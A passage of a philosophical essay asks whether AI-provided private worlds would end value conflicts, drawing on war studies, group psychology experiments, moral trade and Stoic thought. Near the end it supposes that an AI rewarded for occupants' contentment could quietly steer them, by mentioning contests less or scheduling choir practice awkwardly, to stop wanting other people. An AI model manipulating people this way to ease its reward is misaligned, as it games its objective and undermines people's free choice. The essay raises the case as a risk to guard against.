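Missionaries might accept Ben's refusal as long as they had a chance to speak to him first. Several scriptures support this view. In the Book of Ezekiel, God tells the prophet that if he warns the wicked and they ignore him, he has saved himself. Jesus tells his disciples to shake the dust from their feet when they leave a town that will not listen. The Qur'an says that the messenger's duty is only to deliver the message. Most of the American survey questions are also about sharing a faith rather than winning converts.

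In all these passages, however, the messenger at least arrives. Paul asks in his letter to the Romans how people can believe in someone they have never heard of. If Ben has blocked every missionary in advance, even those who only want to deliver a message cannot reach him.

A single invitation, which Ben could delete, might satisfy the missionaries. But other groups would want the same right. If 10,000 groups could each send him one message a year, he would receive about 27 a day. He would probably ask the AI to delete them all unread, including the missionaries' invitation.

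Some missionaries would want more than a chance to speak. Suppose Ann must choose between preaching to a thousand people who all reject her message and staying silent while somebody else converts them. She should preach if she mainly wants to do her duty, but stay silent if she mainly wants them to be saved. McConnell urges churchgoers to keep putting effort into friendships with people who show no interest in early conversations, which suggests that he does not think one refusal is a reason to give up.

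Conversations with willing friends might be enough for a churchgoer who talks about her faith a few times a year. But if Ann believes that Ben faces eternal punishment, she has little reason to give up after he deletes one message. She wants him to hear her again and he wants her to stop, and giving each of them more virtual space would not change that.

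## Whether value conflicts were ever mainly about territory

Ann and Ben would keep disagreeing about her faith however much room each had. Their quarrel supports the weak claim that some value conflicts are not about having room to live by one's own rules. A much stronger claim is that scarce territory was never the main source of such conflicts. If only the weak claim is true, private worlds might still end most conflicts, leaving some difficult ones. If the strong claim is true, private worlds would provide plenty of territory, but people had seldom fought over territory for its own sake.

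Few writers explicitly defend the strong claim. Kojève came close when he traced human history back to fights for prestige, though he did not test the idea on actual wars. Among people who have counted wars, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2013) comes closest in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, but his claim is about great powers, not all conflicts over values.

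### Conflicts of proximity

Roko states the opposing intuition: "Most human conflicts are conflicts of proximity, crimes of opportunity, etc." People living in extreme isolation need very little policing, and hardly anybody pursues a vendetta against someone on another continent. Roko thinks police departments would prevent such vendettas if they did nothing else and could read minds.

Roko is surely right that people mostly fight with those near them, but this does not show that they fight because they are short of space. Suppose two brothers share a large farm and argue every evening about which of them their father preferred. If one moved to Australia, the arguments would probably stop, although neither brother had ever lacked land. Living close together can make people compete for scarce things, but it also lets them annoy each other and see what the other is doing, neither of which has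 much to do with scarcity.

Vendettas across continents may also be rare because they are hard to carry out. A Spaniard in 1500 who detested the heretics of Bohemia could do very little about them. Now that it is easy to insult a stranger in another country, many people do it every day. Roko gives a similar example, complaining that a few people with a lot of leverage want to decide what sort of characters appear in every video game. If distance restrains people mainly by making it hard to act, an AI that could act anywhere for its owner would remove much of that restraint.

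The same doubt applies to countries. Neighbouring states fight each other far more often than distant ones. That may be because they want the same land, but armies can also reach a neighbour more easily, and neighbours have more dealings that can go wrong.

### Land as the thing people fight over

Research on wars between states gives the proximity argument its best support. The political scientist Kalevi Holsti examined 177 international wars fought since 1648 and listed the issues at stake in each. Territory was prominent from the start. Between 1648 and the early eighteenth century, most wars were about land or about who should inherit a throne. Over the next century, disputes over inheritance declined, but territory remained an issue, along with trade and navigation. In *Peace and War* (1991), Holsti describes this mapping of issues as "primarily descriptive", so it shows what the parties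 disputed but not how much each issue contributed to the fighting.

According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans found that 85% of the fatal military conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. This frequently quoted figure would mean less if territorial issues were almost as common in disputes that killed nobody.

In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) compared a large number of disputes in which states had threatened or used force, grouping them by what a state wanted to change: a border, another government's policy, or the other government itself. Disputes over territory were generally more likely than the others to lead to war. They also looked separately at the periods before and after the end of the Second World War, and at disputes between major powers, between minor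 powers, and between one of each.

Most disputes never become wars, whatever they are about. Suppose that 100 disputes over territory led to 12 wars and 100 disputes over policy led to 4. The territorial disputes would have been three times as likely to lead to war, but 88 of them would still have ended without one. Vasquez and Henehan therefore describe territory as an underlying cause of war, but not a sufficient one.

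This comparison counts somewhat against the strong claim. A wish to change another country's policy or government is often a wish about how other people live, like Prude's wish about Lewd. If such wishes were the real source of conflict and land only a pretext, one might expect disputes over policy and government to be more dangerous than disputes over land.

### Standing as the reason they fight

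Lebow (2010) instead asked why states started wars. *Data set and findings*, a chapter of his book *Why Nations Fight*, treats any conflict between states that killed more than 1,000 people as a war, whether or not either side considered itself at war. It includes only wars involving at least one great power or a state trying to become one, which leaves 94 of the roughly 150 wars between states since 1648.

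Lebow's article from the same year, *The Past and Future of War*, sets out the rules for coding motives. "Security" covers wars a state began out of fear, including any war to preserve its territory, independence or system of government. "Interest" means the pursuit of wealth. "Standing" means a state's rank among other states. "Revenge" nearly always meant trying to recover land an enemy had taken in an earlier war. "Other" includes wars leaders started for domestic political reasons and Hitler's attacks on much of Europe, which Lebow thinks defy rational explanation.

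| Motive | Wars | Share of all motives | Share of the 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Interest | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

Some wars had more than one motive, so the last column adds up to more than 100%. Standing was a motive in 11 of the 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of the 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of the 31 in the twentieth.

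The states that already had the most started more than their share of wars. Lebow classes France before 1815 and the United States since 1918 as "dominant" powers, clearly ahead of the other great powers. Dominant powers account for 9% of the years he counts for all the states in the study, but for 24 of the 120 decisions to start a war, or 20%. Having plenty of land and power evidently did not satisfy their leaders. The comparison is slightly circular, however, because contemporaries judged a state's power partly by how well it fought.

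There are several reasons to treat the 58% with caution. Lebow expected to find that standing mattered, and he did the coding himself. He tried to compensate by choosing other motives whenever he could. He gave security equal weight in the First World War, for example, although he believed that standing had mattered more to the leaders of Germany and Austria. But leaders rarely act for just one reason, and another historian could read the same documents differently. Lebow also coded only the side that started each war and, as he points out, the states that were attacked were certainly worried about their security.

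Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) tests a similar idea in a way that depends less on one person's reading of history. Renshon estimated each state's status from the embassies it received, giving more weight to those from high-status states. States were more likely to start conflicts when they received less recognition than expected for their economic and military strength. Embassies are a rough measure of status, since a government may open one to sell machinery. Steven Ward has also questioned the evidence that fighting raises a state's diplomatic rank, but a leader might go to war for status even if war was a poor way to get it.

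### How both findings can be true

Holsti, Vasquez and Henehan recorded what states fought over, while Lebow recorded their motives for fighting. He distinguishes these motives from war aims and says there is "no necessary correlation between the two." A king might try to conquer a province for glory or for taxes.

Frederick the Great's attack on Austria in 1740 shows how territory and status can both motivate a war. Prussia was a rising power, and Frederick wanted Silesia, a rich Austrian province, which he eventually kept. He later admitted that he had attacked partly because he wanted people to talk about him, although the war would usually be listed as a territorial one. If Austria had offered him an equally rich province elsewhere, he could have collected the same taxes, but he would not have shown Europe that Prussia could beat a great power.

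More room would therefore have satisfied some of the reasons for wanting land and not others.

| What someone wants from a piece of land | Would the same amount of new land do? |
|---|---|
| Food, income or space to live | Yes |
| A holy city or ancestral home | Only if a copy would do |
| Rule over the people who live there | Only if those people moved too |
| Proof of having beaten a rival | No |

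States' territorial demands are usually limited, which suggests that they seldom want land in general. *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war* (Schultz and Goemans, 2019) mapped the areas that states claimed from one another between 1947 and 2000. Most states claimed a limited area with clear boundaries, though they could in principle have demanded as much land as their armies could take. The size of a claim had little to do with the claimant's strength, and it did not change even when the balance of power shifted sharply. States that claimed less were also more likely to get something.

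This fits the idea that governments want particular places, but they may also limit their claims because new land comes with inhabitants, who may be expensive to govern and may not want to be governed. A state that limits its claims for this reason might still gladly accept the same land if it were empty. Private worlds would offer empty land, so states' modest claims do not prove that people would have no use for more room.

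### Why land that can be divided need not cause a war

Even when two states want the same land only for its income, scarcity alone does not explain why they fight, because they could divide the land instead. Miller (2021) compares the situation to haggling in a bazaar, though a buyer walks away when haggling fails, while states may go to war. Lake and Wan (2025) state the general argument that, because both sides lose something by fighting, some bargain must exist that both would prefer to war.

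Suppose two kings dispute a valley worth 100 points. The first has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war. The first king would lose 10 points by fighting, and the second would lose 15.

- The first king expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points from a war.
- The second expects 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 points.

If the two kings divide the valley so that the first gets land worth between 50 and 75 points and the second gets the rest, neither does worse than he would by fighting. A smaller valley would be worth less to both, but as long as it could be divided, some peaceful division would still be better than war.

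The best-known version of this argument is James Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Powell (2006) summarises the three reasons Fearon considered for why states might still fight. They may lack information, as when each king believes he has the stronger army. They may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, though they could still take turns or draw lots if they trusted each other to accept the result.

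Fearon also analysed a case in which the land itself causes a problem of trust. In that model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the state that holds more is more likely to win a later war. Giving up one hill may matter little in itself but make the next one harder to defend. Computing capacity could raise the same problem if owners could use it as a weapon, so even people with more than they need might refuse to give any up.

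Lebow (2025) objects that real leaders do not reason like the kings in this example. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, he studied 88 wars and military interventions since 1945 and found serious miscalculations in nearly three-quarters of them. The leaders often ignored available information that would have corrected them. Very few of the 88 had identifiable economic motives.

The desire for standing also changes the bargain. Lebow argues that leaders who seek honour may care more about facing a risk bravely than about winning. Suppose the first king values the glory of fighting at 30 points, whatever the outcome. He now expects 80 points from a war, while the second king still expects 25. For both to prefer peace, the valley would have to provide 105 points, but it is worth only 100. Giving each king a new valley would not help, because the first would still expect to gain more by fighting for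 the old one. He might lose interest in the old valley once he had another, but that would mean he had not been seeking glory.

### Two groups of boys at a summer camp

Historical wars have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one. Psychologists can test a single cause of conflict on a small scale by creating groups and deciding what they compete for.

In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The researchers divided the boys into two groups and kept them apart for about a week. They then announced a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reconcile them. The boys became friendlier only after the researchers gave them problems that neither group could solve alone,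 such as a failure of the camp's water supply.

Sherif concluded that groups become hostile when they compete for something that only one of them can have. In his summer camp experiment, the main thing the researchers made scarce was victory, because the tournament had only one first place. The boys had plenty of room, and the researchers could easily have bought prizes for everybody.

The first week partly supports Roko, since the groups did not fight while they were apart. But any theory would predict this, because neither group yet knew that the other existed. After they became enemies, working on a common problem improved their opinions of each other. Separating them would have stopped the raids but might not have changed those opinions.

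The experiment is also less convincing than its fame suggests. Sherif had tried something similar the year before, but those boys had made friends before he divided them, and they would not turn against each other even when the staff secretly provoked them. Gina Perry describes that camp in *The Lost Boys* (2018) and argues that the staff at Robbers Cave helped to create the conflict they were supposed to observe. In 1983 Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer reported that English scouts who already knew each other well competed in their patrols at camp without becoming hostile. Competition for scarce prizes may therefore cause little hostility among people who have other ties, but people who had spent forty years in separate worlds would have fewer of those ties.

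### Giving up points to stay ahead

In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues removed nearly every ordinary reason for conflict between groups. They showed teenage boys in Bristol pictures by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, then split them into two groups at random, telling each boy that his group was based on which painter he preferred. The groups never met as groups, and no boy knew who else was in his own. Each boy then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two anonymous boys, one from each group, and could not give any to himself.

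The researchers offered a fixed set of options. The table shows five of the thirteen options in one such set.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in one's own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Boy in the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

Option E is the best for both recipients, and the researchers paid for everything, so no one had to go without. But the boys' choices leaned towards the left of the table. They gave a member of their own group fewer points than they could have, to keep him ahead of, or at least not far behind, a member of the other group. Many also seem to have cared about fairness, which pulled their choices towards the middle.

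Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed a less competitive explanation. Each boy's own payment came from other boys' choices, so he may have favoured his group because he expected its members to favour him. When the researchers ran a version in which participants' payments did not depend on one another, the favouritism largely disappeared. But reciprocity does not explain everything Tajfel found, because a boy who only wanted to help his group should have chosen E. Amélie Mummendey's research also found that people usually favour their own group much less, or not at all, when they have to share out something unpleasant, such as bursts of noise.

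These experiments show that people can care about being ahead when nothing useful is scarce, but not that they would kill for it. A preference for Klee is hardly a value people live by, and the boys who chose A or B gave up only a few pence of somebody else's money.

### Offers that make people angrier

Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007), in "Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict", studied people with far more at stake. They asked Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza to consider peace deals that would give up land, and Palestinian refugees to consider deals that would give up their claim to return to former homes in Israel. Palestinian students also took part. Some participants read about a deal with nothing added. Others read about the same deal plus a large material benefit for their own side, such as money. The rest read a version in which the other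 side also made a painful symbolic concession.

The results depended on whether people regarded the issue as sacred, meaning they thought it wrong to trade it for any benefit. Adding money to the deal made people who held it sacred more opposed, angrier and more supportive of violence. Their opposition softened when the other side gave up something sacred of its own, even though they gained nothing material from this.

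Land was at the centre of this dispute, but the settlers did not think other land could replace it. They might react to an offer of spacious virtual hills much as they did to the money. A gesture from the enemy did help, but it had to come from the actual enemy. A Palestinian leader designed for a settler's private world could make any concession the settler liked without giving anything up.

The participants were responding to imaginary deals, and people may take a harder line in a survey than they would in a negotiation. They may also hold their absolute values less firmly than they say. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who had declared a value untouchable often allowed exceptions when they considered small or unlikely sacrifices. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues later found a similar reaction in Iran to material offers over the country's nuclear programme, but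 only among the small minority who treated the programme as sacred, so such offers may work well with everyone else.

### Judging the two claims

The weak claim, that some value conflicts are not about territory, is true. The boys in Bristol had nothing to fight over and still gave up points to stay ahead, and some participants in the study of sacred values became angrier when the researchers offered them more. Prude's wish that Lewd not read a book is a hypothetical example of the same kind of conflict.

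The strong claim goes too far. One counterexample is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own lands and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and move. This crude archipelago largely kept the peace between the two faiths for about sixty years. At least some of those fighting over religion were evidently prepared to stop once they had places of their own. But the arrangement excluded Calvinists, and princes kept arguing about which lands belonged to which faith.

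The Puritans who settled Massachusetts are evidence for both sides. They crossed an ocean to live by their own rules, so room was clearly part of what they wanted. Other people already lived on the land, which led to wars over territory. Dissenters whom the Puritans banished could settle in nearby Rhode Island, and many did. But between 1659 and 1661 the colony hanged four Quakers. Mary Dyer, one of the four, had a home in Rhode Island, just as the colonists had theirs in Massachusetts, but she kept coming back to Boston to protest against the laws that banished Quakers.

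The statistics on wars cannot support the strong claim, because they barely measure conflicts over values. Holsti and Lebow both begin in 1648, with the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War, and so leave out the worst of Europe's wars of religion. Lebow has no category for faith or ideology. Both also count wars between states, whereas people have fought over values at least as often within one country, through civil wars, persecution, and laws about what neighbours may read or do on a Sunday. Nobody has coded the motives behind all of these internal conflicts. Many may have been about space, as Roko supposes, since a person who objects to a noisy market outside her church may not mind one ten miles away.

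People have often fought over land, but in many of the best-studied cases they wanted a particular piece of it or wanted to prove something by winning it. The same amount of land elsewhere would not have satisfied them. The share of all value conflicts that fit this pattern is unknown.

### Plentiful room and optional contact

No society has ever had room for everyone to live exactly as they liked, so history can mislead us in both directions. It may, for example, make the desire for status look more dangerous than it would be in private worlds. States used to win recognition as great powers mainly by winning wars, and the land they conquered was the visible result. If anyone could have as much land as they wanted, owning it would impress nobody, and people might compete at something harmless.

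A motive for war has faded in this way before. Six of the wars that Lebow attributes to interest took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when governments thought that the world contained a fixed amount of wealth. Lebow argues that such wars almost ended once leaders learned that trade could make both sides richer. Leaders' beliefs about wealth had changed, though land and gold were as limited as before.

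Lebow expected wars for standing to decline too, though for a different reason. Countries such as Canada and Japan now claim respect for their wealth, their treatment of their citizens, and their help to poorer states. The more ways there are to earn respect, the less any state needs to win wars for it. This applies Friedman's idea of many ladders to countries, and it does not require them to separate. Progress has been uneven, and Lebow now thinks the great powers, on the whole, have yet to learn that war no longer brings them status.

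Findings about states also may not apply to individuals in private worlds. Lebow argues that ordinary citizens support wars fought for standing partly because they feel better about themselves when their country wins. Someone with no country might lose this source of pride and the hostility that goes with it. But the boys in Bristol started favouring their own group within a few minutes, based on an invented taste in painting, so people who stayed in touch across worlds could probably find new groups to join.

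In other respects the record may make people look more tolerant than they are. If someone wants to punish strangers on the other side of the world but cannot afford a ship to reach them, the statistics will not record that wish. Scarcity also restrains people, because anyone who spends resources on hurting others has less to live on. Bob, who needed only a tenth of his computing capacity, would not be restrained in this way. Thomas Cederborg made a similar point against Roko's scheme, which lets people cancel computations in other people's worlds by giving up as much capacity as those computations use. Ten people with as much to spare as Bob could shut down the entire worlds of nine people they disliked and still have all the capacity they needed.

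## Arrangements for the desires that private worlds leave unmet

Even with unlimited room, the swimmer would need rivals, Nora would need readers, and Ann would want Ben to share her faith. People could also meet in shared places outside their private worlds, bargain with one another, pay to have something in another world stopped, or try to stop wanting what they cannot get.

### Shared places with a way home

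Yampolskiy would allow visits and shared universes, so the swimmer could enter a county championship against real people who had chosen to come, then return to her private world. The geologist could join an academy whose members agreed to read one another's work and answer objections. A choir could give its singers the mutual appreciation that Rawls thought was normally enough for self-respect. Because the other members would be independent minds, these groups could provide real rank, esteem and recognition, as well as influence over people who stay by choice, but not a concession from a critic who refused to join.

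Losing is more bearable for people who can return to a private world. An employee at the bottom of a firm's ranking usually can't just leave, because he needs the wages, and a child who always comes last at games still has to go back to school. A swimmer with a private world would lose only the race. If she minded too much, she could stop going back, and the other swimmers would no longer be part of her reference group.

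But if losers leave, the winners can no longer rank above them. Suppose ten people compete every week and always finish in the same order, and whoever comes last never returns. The table uses the scoring from Pagano's definition, which gives each competitor one point for each person they beat and minus one for each person who beats them.

| Week | Entrants | Winner's share | Share of the entrant who began in fifth place |
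|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +9 | +1 |
| 2 | 9 | +8 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | +4 | −4 |
| 9 | 2 | +1 | Gone |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Gone |

The swimmer who began in fifth place swims as well in week six as in week one, but she is now last because everyone ranked below her has gone home, so she goes home too. In week ten only the winner is left, and he has no rank because there is no one to compare him with.

The contest need not collapse completely, because people also come for the company and the exercise. Suppose these are worth 4 points a week to everyone, and staying at home is worth 0. With *n* entrants, the last one has a share of −(*n* − 1), and so stays only if

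4 − (*n* − 1) ≥ 0

which means that *n* is at most 5. Five people leave and five remain. If the company were worth 9 points, all ten would stay. As in Nozick's stable worlds, the winners can keep only people who gain enough from being there.

### Losing players in Call of Duty

Activision, which publishes the online shooting game Call of Duty, says in *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) that badly outclassed players tend to quit matches or stop playing. The company normally groups players partly by skill. The paper describes a test in which Activision loosened this grouping for half of its North American players. In that half, fewer of the less skilled 90% came back within two weeks than in the other half, and more of the top 10% did.

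Activision predicts that if this continued, the game would keep losing players, much as the weekly contest does. As weaker players left, those in the top 10% would fall to the top 20% and then the top 30%, until they too started losing and left. The test lasted only about a month, too short to show whether this would happen. The company also has a commercial interest in defending its system. Weaker players may have left because constant defeat is dull, not because they minded their rank.

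Barankay (2011), in *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, tested the effect of rank more directly. He hired people online to analyse images and told a randomly chosen group how their performance ranked, although rank had no effect on pay. Those who learned their rank were 30% less likely to return to work, and those who returned were 22% less productive. Telling people their rank can therefore drive them away, but the experiment does not show that the lowest-ranked leave first, because people with very low ranks did not react measurably differently from people with very high ones.

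Organisers can keep more losing players from quitting by matching people of similar ability. In a Call of Duty game with little skill matching, players in the bottom tenth finished in the lower half of a match nearly 90% of the time. In a game with tighter matching, they did so about 75% of the time. The best players lose out because they get fewer easy wins. When Activision tried even tighter matching, 90% of players quit less often, but the most skilled had a worse time, and the company dropped the change.

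Relying on volunteers does not solve the problem. According to Dexerto's *Activision defends skill-based matchmaking in CoD*, Call of Duty's developers considered offering separate matches that ignored skill, but testing suggested that mainly strong players would join. A swimming club could instead use handicaps, as golfers do, so that weaker swimmers sometimes win. But a win would then be weaker evidence that someone is the best swimmer in the county, which is what some swimmers want to be.

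### Paying people to stay

The winners could also pay the losers, as Frank thinks firms do when they compensate workers for low rank. In the weekly contest, with company worth 4 points, the bottom three of the ten entrants are 1, 3 and 5 points worse off than at home, so keeping them would take payments worth at least 9 points a week. Each of the top five is 5 points better off with ten entrants than with five, so each could pay 1.8 points and still gain.

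People who want rank or attention from others would have to offer something in return that private worlds do not already provide, such as their time. The winner of Monday's race could spend Tuesday in the audience for a loser's comedy act. Such exchanges suit people who want different things at different times. They fail for someone who insists on winning every day, or whose company nobody wants. They also do not guarantee admiration, since an audience that comes only to return a favor is obliged only to watch.

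People might prefer gambling for high rank to compensating those without it. *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003) analyses a market in which the supply of ranks is fixed and high rank makes other goods more enjoyable, partly by giving access to clubs and friends. Suppose two people share 100 units of goods, and each person's enjoyment is the square root of their goods, doubled for whoever ranks higher.

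| Arrangement | Goods for higher rank | Goods for lower rank | Enjoyment of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate the lower-ranked person | 20 | 80 | 8.9 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Toss a coin for both rank and goods | 80 | 20 | 17.9 and 4.5 | 11.2 |

Before the toss, both people expect to do better by gambling. But if a private world offers the loser more than 4.5, the loser will return to it once the coin lands, and the winner will have nobody to outrank. Easy exit therefore favours compensation over gambling, unless people can commit to staying.

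### Bargains between people with different morals

People can also make bargains about right and wrong. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the world is better for the trade, though each makes a small sacrifice.

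Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. An onlooker points out that their gifts will roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to arrange such swaps between donors to the two main American parties, but it closed before arranging any, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

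Two rival missionary groups that were only winning members from each other could make a similar deal. They could agree to stop recruiting each other's members and put the effort into visiting lonely people, which both might consider a duty.

Moral trade therefore helps people who have preferences about how others live, as long as they also care about something else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how well the long-term future could go, suggests that people with similar concerns can have less to gain from each other. Annie and Bob worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Either worshipper could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, since no act of worship can honour both gods. People can also trade only what they can choose to do. Ann might persuade Ben to attend her service in exchange for a year without messages, but he cannot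 choose to share her belief.

The traders have to trust each other. Paul might eat meat in secret, but Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could enforce contracts well enough to prevent this. Victoria also needs to trust that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls "counterfactual trust". Paul himself may not know what he would have done, and enforcing the contract would not reveal it.

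A trade that improves the world by the standards of the two people who make it can also make the world worse by somebody else's. Ord thinks the benefits would usually outweigh this harm if people of all views took part.

### Paying people to give up hostile wishes

Steve, the heretic whom Bob wants an AI to punish, might try to bargain with his enemies. Suppose 1,000 people know about Steve and ten of them want him punished. He offers each of the ten 1% of his computing capacity to drop the wish, giving up 10% in all. If the others hear of the offer, they have a reason to want him punished too. If ninety of them join in and he gives each the same share, he has nothing left, and the people who always wished him well receive nothing.

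Some of the ninety would only be pretending, and an AI that could read their minds might expose them. Others could come to really want Steve punished, by spending their evenings with Bob or by asking an AI to instil the wish, and mind-reading would not catch them. In a milder example from Ord, a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers they thought made things worse. Steve may not be able to stop paying so easily if his enemies will punish him when the payments end.

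Steve could pay only those who hated heretics before he announced the offer, but people who expected an offer would start hating heretics early. A safer approach, which Vanessa Kosoy's two-stage bargaining takes, would be to treat freedom from punishment as something Steve already has and doesn't need to buy. Bob could still offer Steve something to give up his heresy, and Steve could refuse without becoming worse off.

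Victoria and Paul each consider the world better than if they had never met, which distinguishes their trade from a threat. In Forethought's example of a threat, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. Forethought is not sure that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats and still be stable and acceptable to everyone.

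### Destroying resources to stop a computation

Under a scheme that Roko calls "simulated war on narrow issues", people could cancel a computation in someone else's world by giving up as many resources as were meant for it. The system would destroy both sets of resources. People who hated a particular computation would then have less reason to attack the machinery that runs everybody's worlds. Since both sides would lose resources, they would also have a reason to negotiate first.

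The scheme serves people with strong preferences about how others live, including good preferences. Suppose Cara uses two units of capacity to beat her conscious servants. Ann could give up two units to stop the beating, provided the system let her cancel it without cancelling the servants. But Cara could start again the next day. If neither gave way, whoever had more capacity to spare would prevail, regardless of who had the better reason.

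To put numbers on Thomas Cederborg's counterexample, suppose nineteen people have 100 units each. Ten of them need only 10 units each to live as they like, and they want to kill the other nine.

| | The ten | The nine |
|---|---|---|
| Units at the start | 1,000 | 900 |
| Units destroyed | 900 | 900 |
| Units left | 100 | 0 |

The ten still have everything they need. The nine have no capacity left, which would kill them if they lived as software. A majority could do the same on a larger scale. If 55 people out of 100 destroyed the resources of the other 45, they would burn 90% of everything and still have about 18 units each.

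Threats would make the scheme more dangerous, because the ten would use none of their spare capacity when a victim gave in. They could order one person after another to live differently, and would run out of spare capacity only after nine people had chosen to die rather than obey. The threats would be credible, because the ten would rather destroy someone who refused than leave that person alone.

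Roko replies that the system should ban threats, as countries ban protection rackets, while still letting people destroy their own resources in protest. Cederborg answers that a ban would not help against people who would happily carry out the threat anyway, since they could destroy the nine without warning. Roko also argues that a majority prepared to destroy so much to hurt a minority would have used its resources to prevent a system that forbade this. Cederborg disagrees, because people may be willing to hurt others when they lose nothing they value, without caring enough to fight over it beforehand.

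Requiring people to burn more units to cancel a computation would limit the damage. If cancelling a computation took nine times as many units as running it, the ten could destroy only one world. But Ann would then need 18 units to stop a beating that Cara ran with two. Any ratio high enough to protect harmless people from their enemies would also protect Cara from Ann. Protecting both the servants and the nine would require rules about which computations people may run and which they may cancel, regardless of how much anyone is willing to burn.

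### Giving up the wish for rank

The remaining possibility is to change what people want. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that our desires and judgments are up to us but our reputation is not. In his *Handbook*, he discusses someone who was not invited to a dinner. He says the host sells dinners for praise and attention, much as a grocer sells lettuces for a small coin. The uninvited person has not had to flatter the host, just as someone who doesn't buy a lettuce keeps the coin.

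Buddhist teachers list fame, disrepute, praise and blame among the worldly conditions that come and go, and say that wise people do not cling to them. Buddhist texts also treat it as a form of conceit to think oneself superior, inferior or even equal to others, so the aim is to stop comparing rather than to feel content with a low place. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings, says that peaceful people live happily because they have given up both victory and defeat.

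Giving up a desire suits private worlds well. A person can give up the wish for rank without needing anyone else to watch or lose, and an AI might help them do quickly what takes a monk decades. This could help people who want rank, fame or an admission from their critics. The person who changes loses the most, though others may lose something too, as when a contest loses one of its best competitors.

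The usual objection to removing a desire is that this does not satisfy it. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared this approach to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Whether anything is lost depends on why satisfying desires is good.

| View | Desire satisfied | Desire given up | Desire unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction is good in itself | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only frustration matters | 0 | 0 | −1 |

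The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended the view in the bottom row in 1998. An example by Derek Parfit gives it some support. Parfit imagined an offer to make someone addicted to a harmless drug and then supply it for life. The addict would wake every morning with a strong desire and always satisfy it, but few of us would think this made the addict's life better. However, if only frustration matters, someone who never wanted anything is as well off as someone who got everything they wanted, which many people find hard to believe. If satisfaction is good in itself, a swimmer who gives up her ambition is better off than one who keeps losing, but worse off than one who wins.

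Some desires matter only while we have them. Someone who stops craving chocolate has no reason to regret the chocolate they didn't eat. Ann's wish that Cara stop beating her servants is different, because if Ann took a pill that stopped her from minding, the beatings would continue and the servants would have lost an ally. Ann should therefore refuse the pill for the servants' sake. If she believes that Ben will miss heaven, she has the same reason to keep wanting to convert him. Changing the desire works much better for people who want to be admired than for people who want someone else to be safe.

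### Free choice and sour grapes

Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* after the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this unintended adaptation with deliberately planning one's own character. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would have given up the wish even if they could have satisfied it. A sceptic might suspect Epictetus of making the best of slavery, but this is harder to suspect of Marcus Aurelius, who held similar views while emperor of Rome, or of the Buddha, who according to tradition gave up the life of a prince.

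Adaptation can hide serious deprivation, because people who have learned to expect little may not complain. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows said so, although widows were generally worse off.

An occupant who spent thirty years without independent minds might stop missing them. If an AI's designers rewarded it for keeping occupants contented, it would have a reason to encourage that loss of interest, because dulling the wish for an audience would be easier than finding one. Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI that will not "directly hack the agent" to improve its score, but the AI could dull the wish without touching anyone's brain. It could mention contests less often each year, or schedule choir practice at an awkward hour, until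 the occupant stopped caring.

A free choice therefore requires more than consent. The swimmer should know which contests are still open to her, and the idea of giving up her ambition should not come from an AI that would find her easier to please without it. She should also be able to reverse the change, but once she no longer wants to win, she may see no reason to want her ambition back. She could arrange beforehand for the AI to restore it after a year. She could then compete for another season and decide again, having lived both with and without the ambition.
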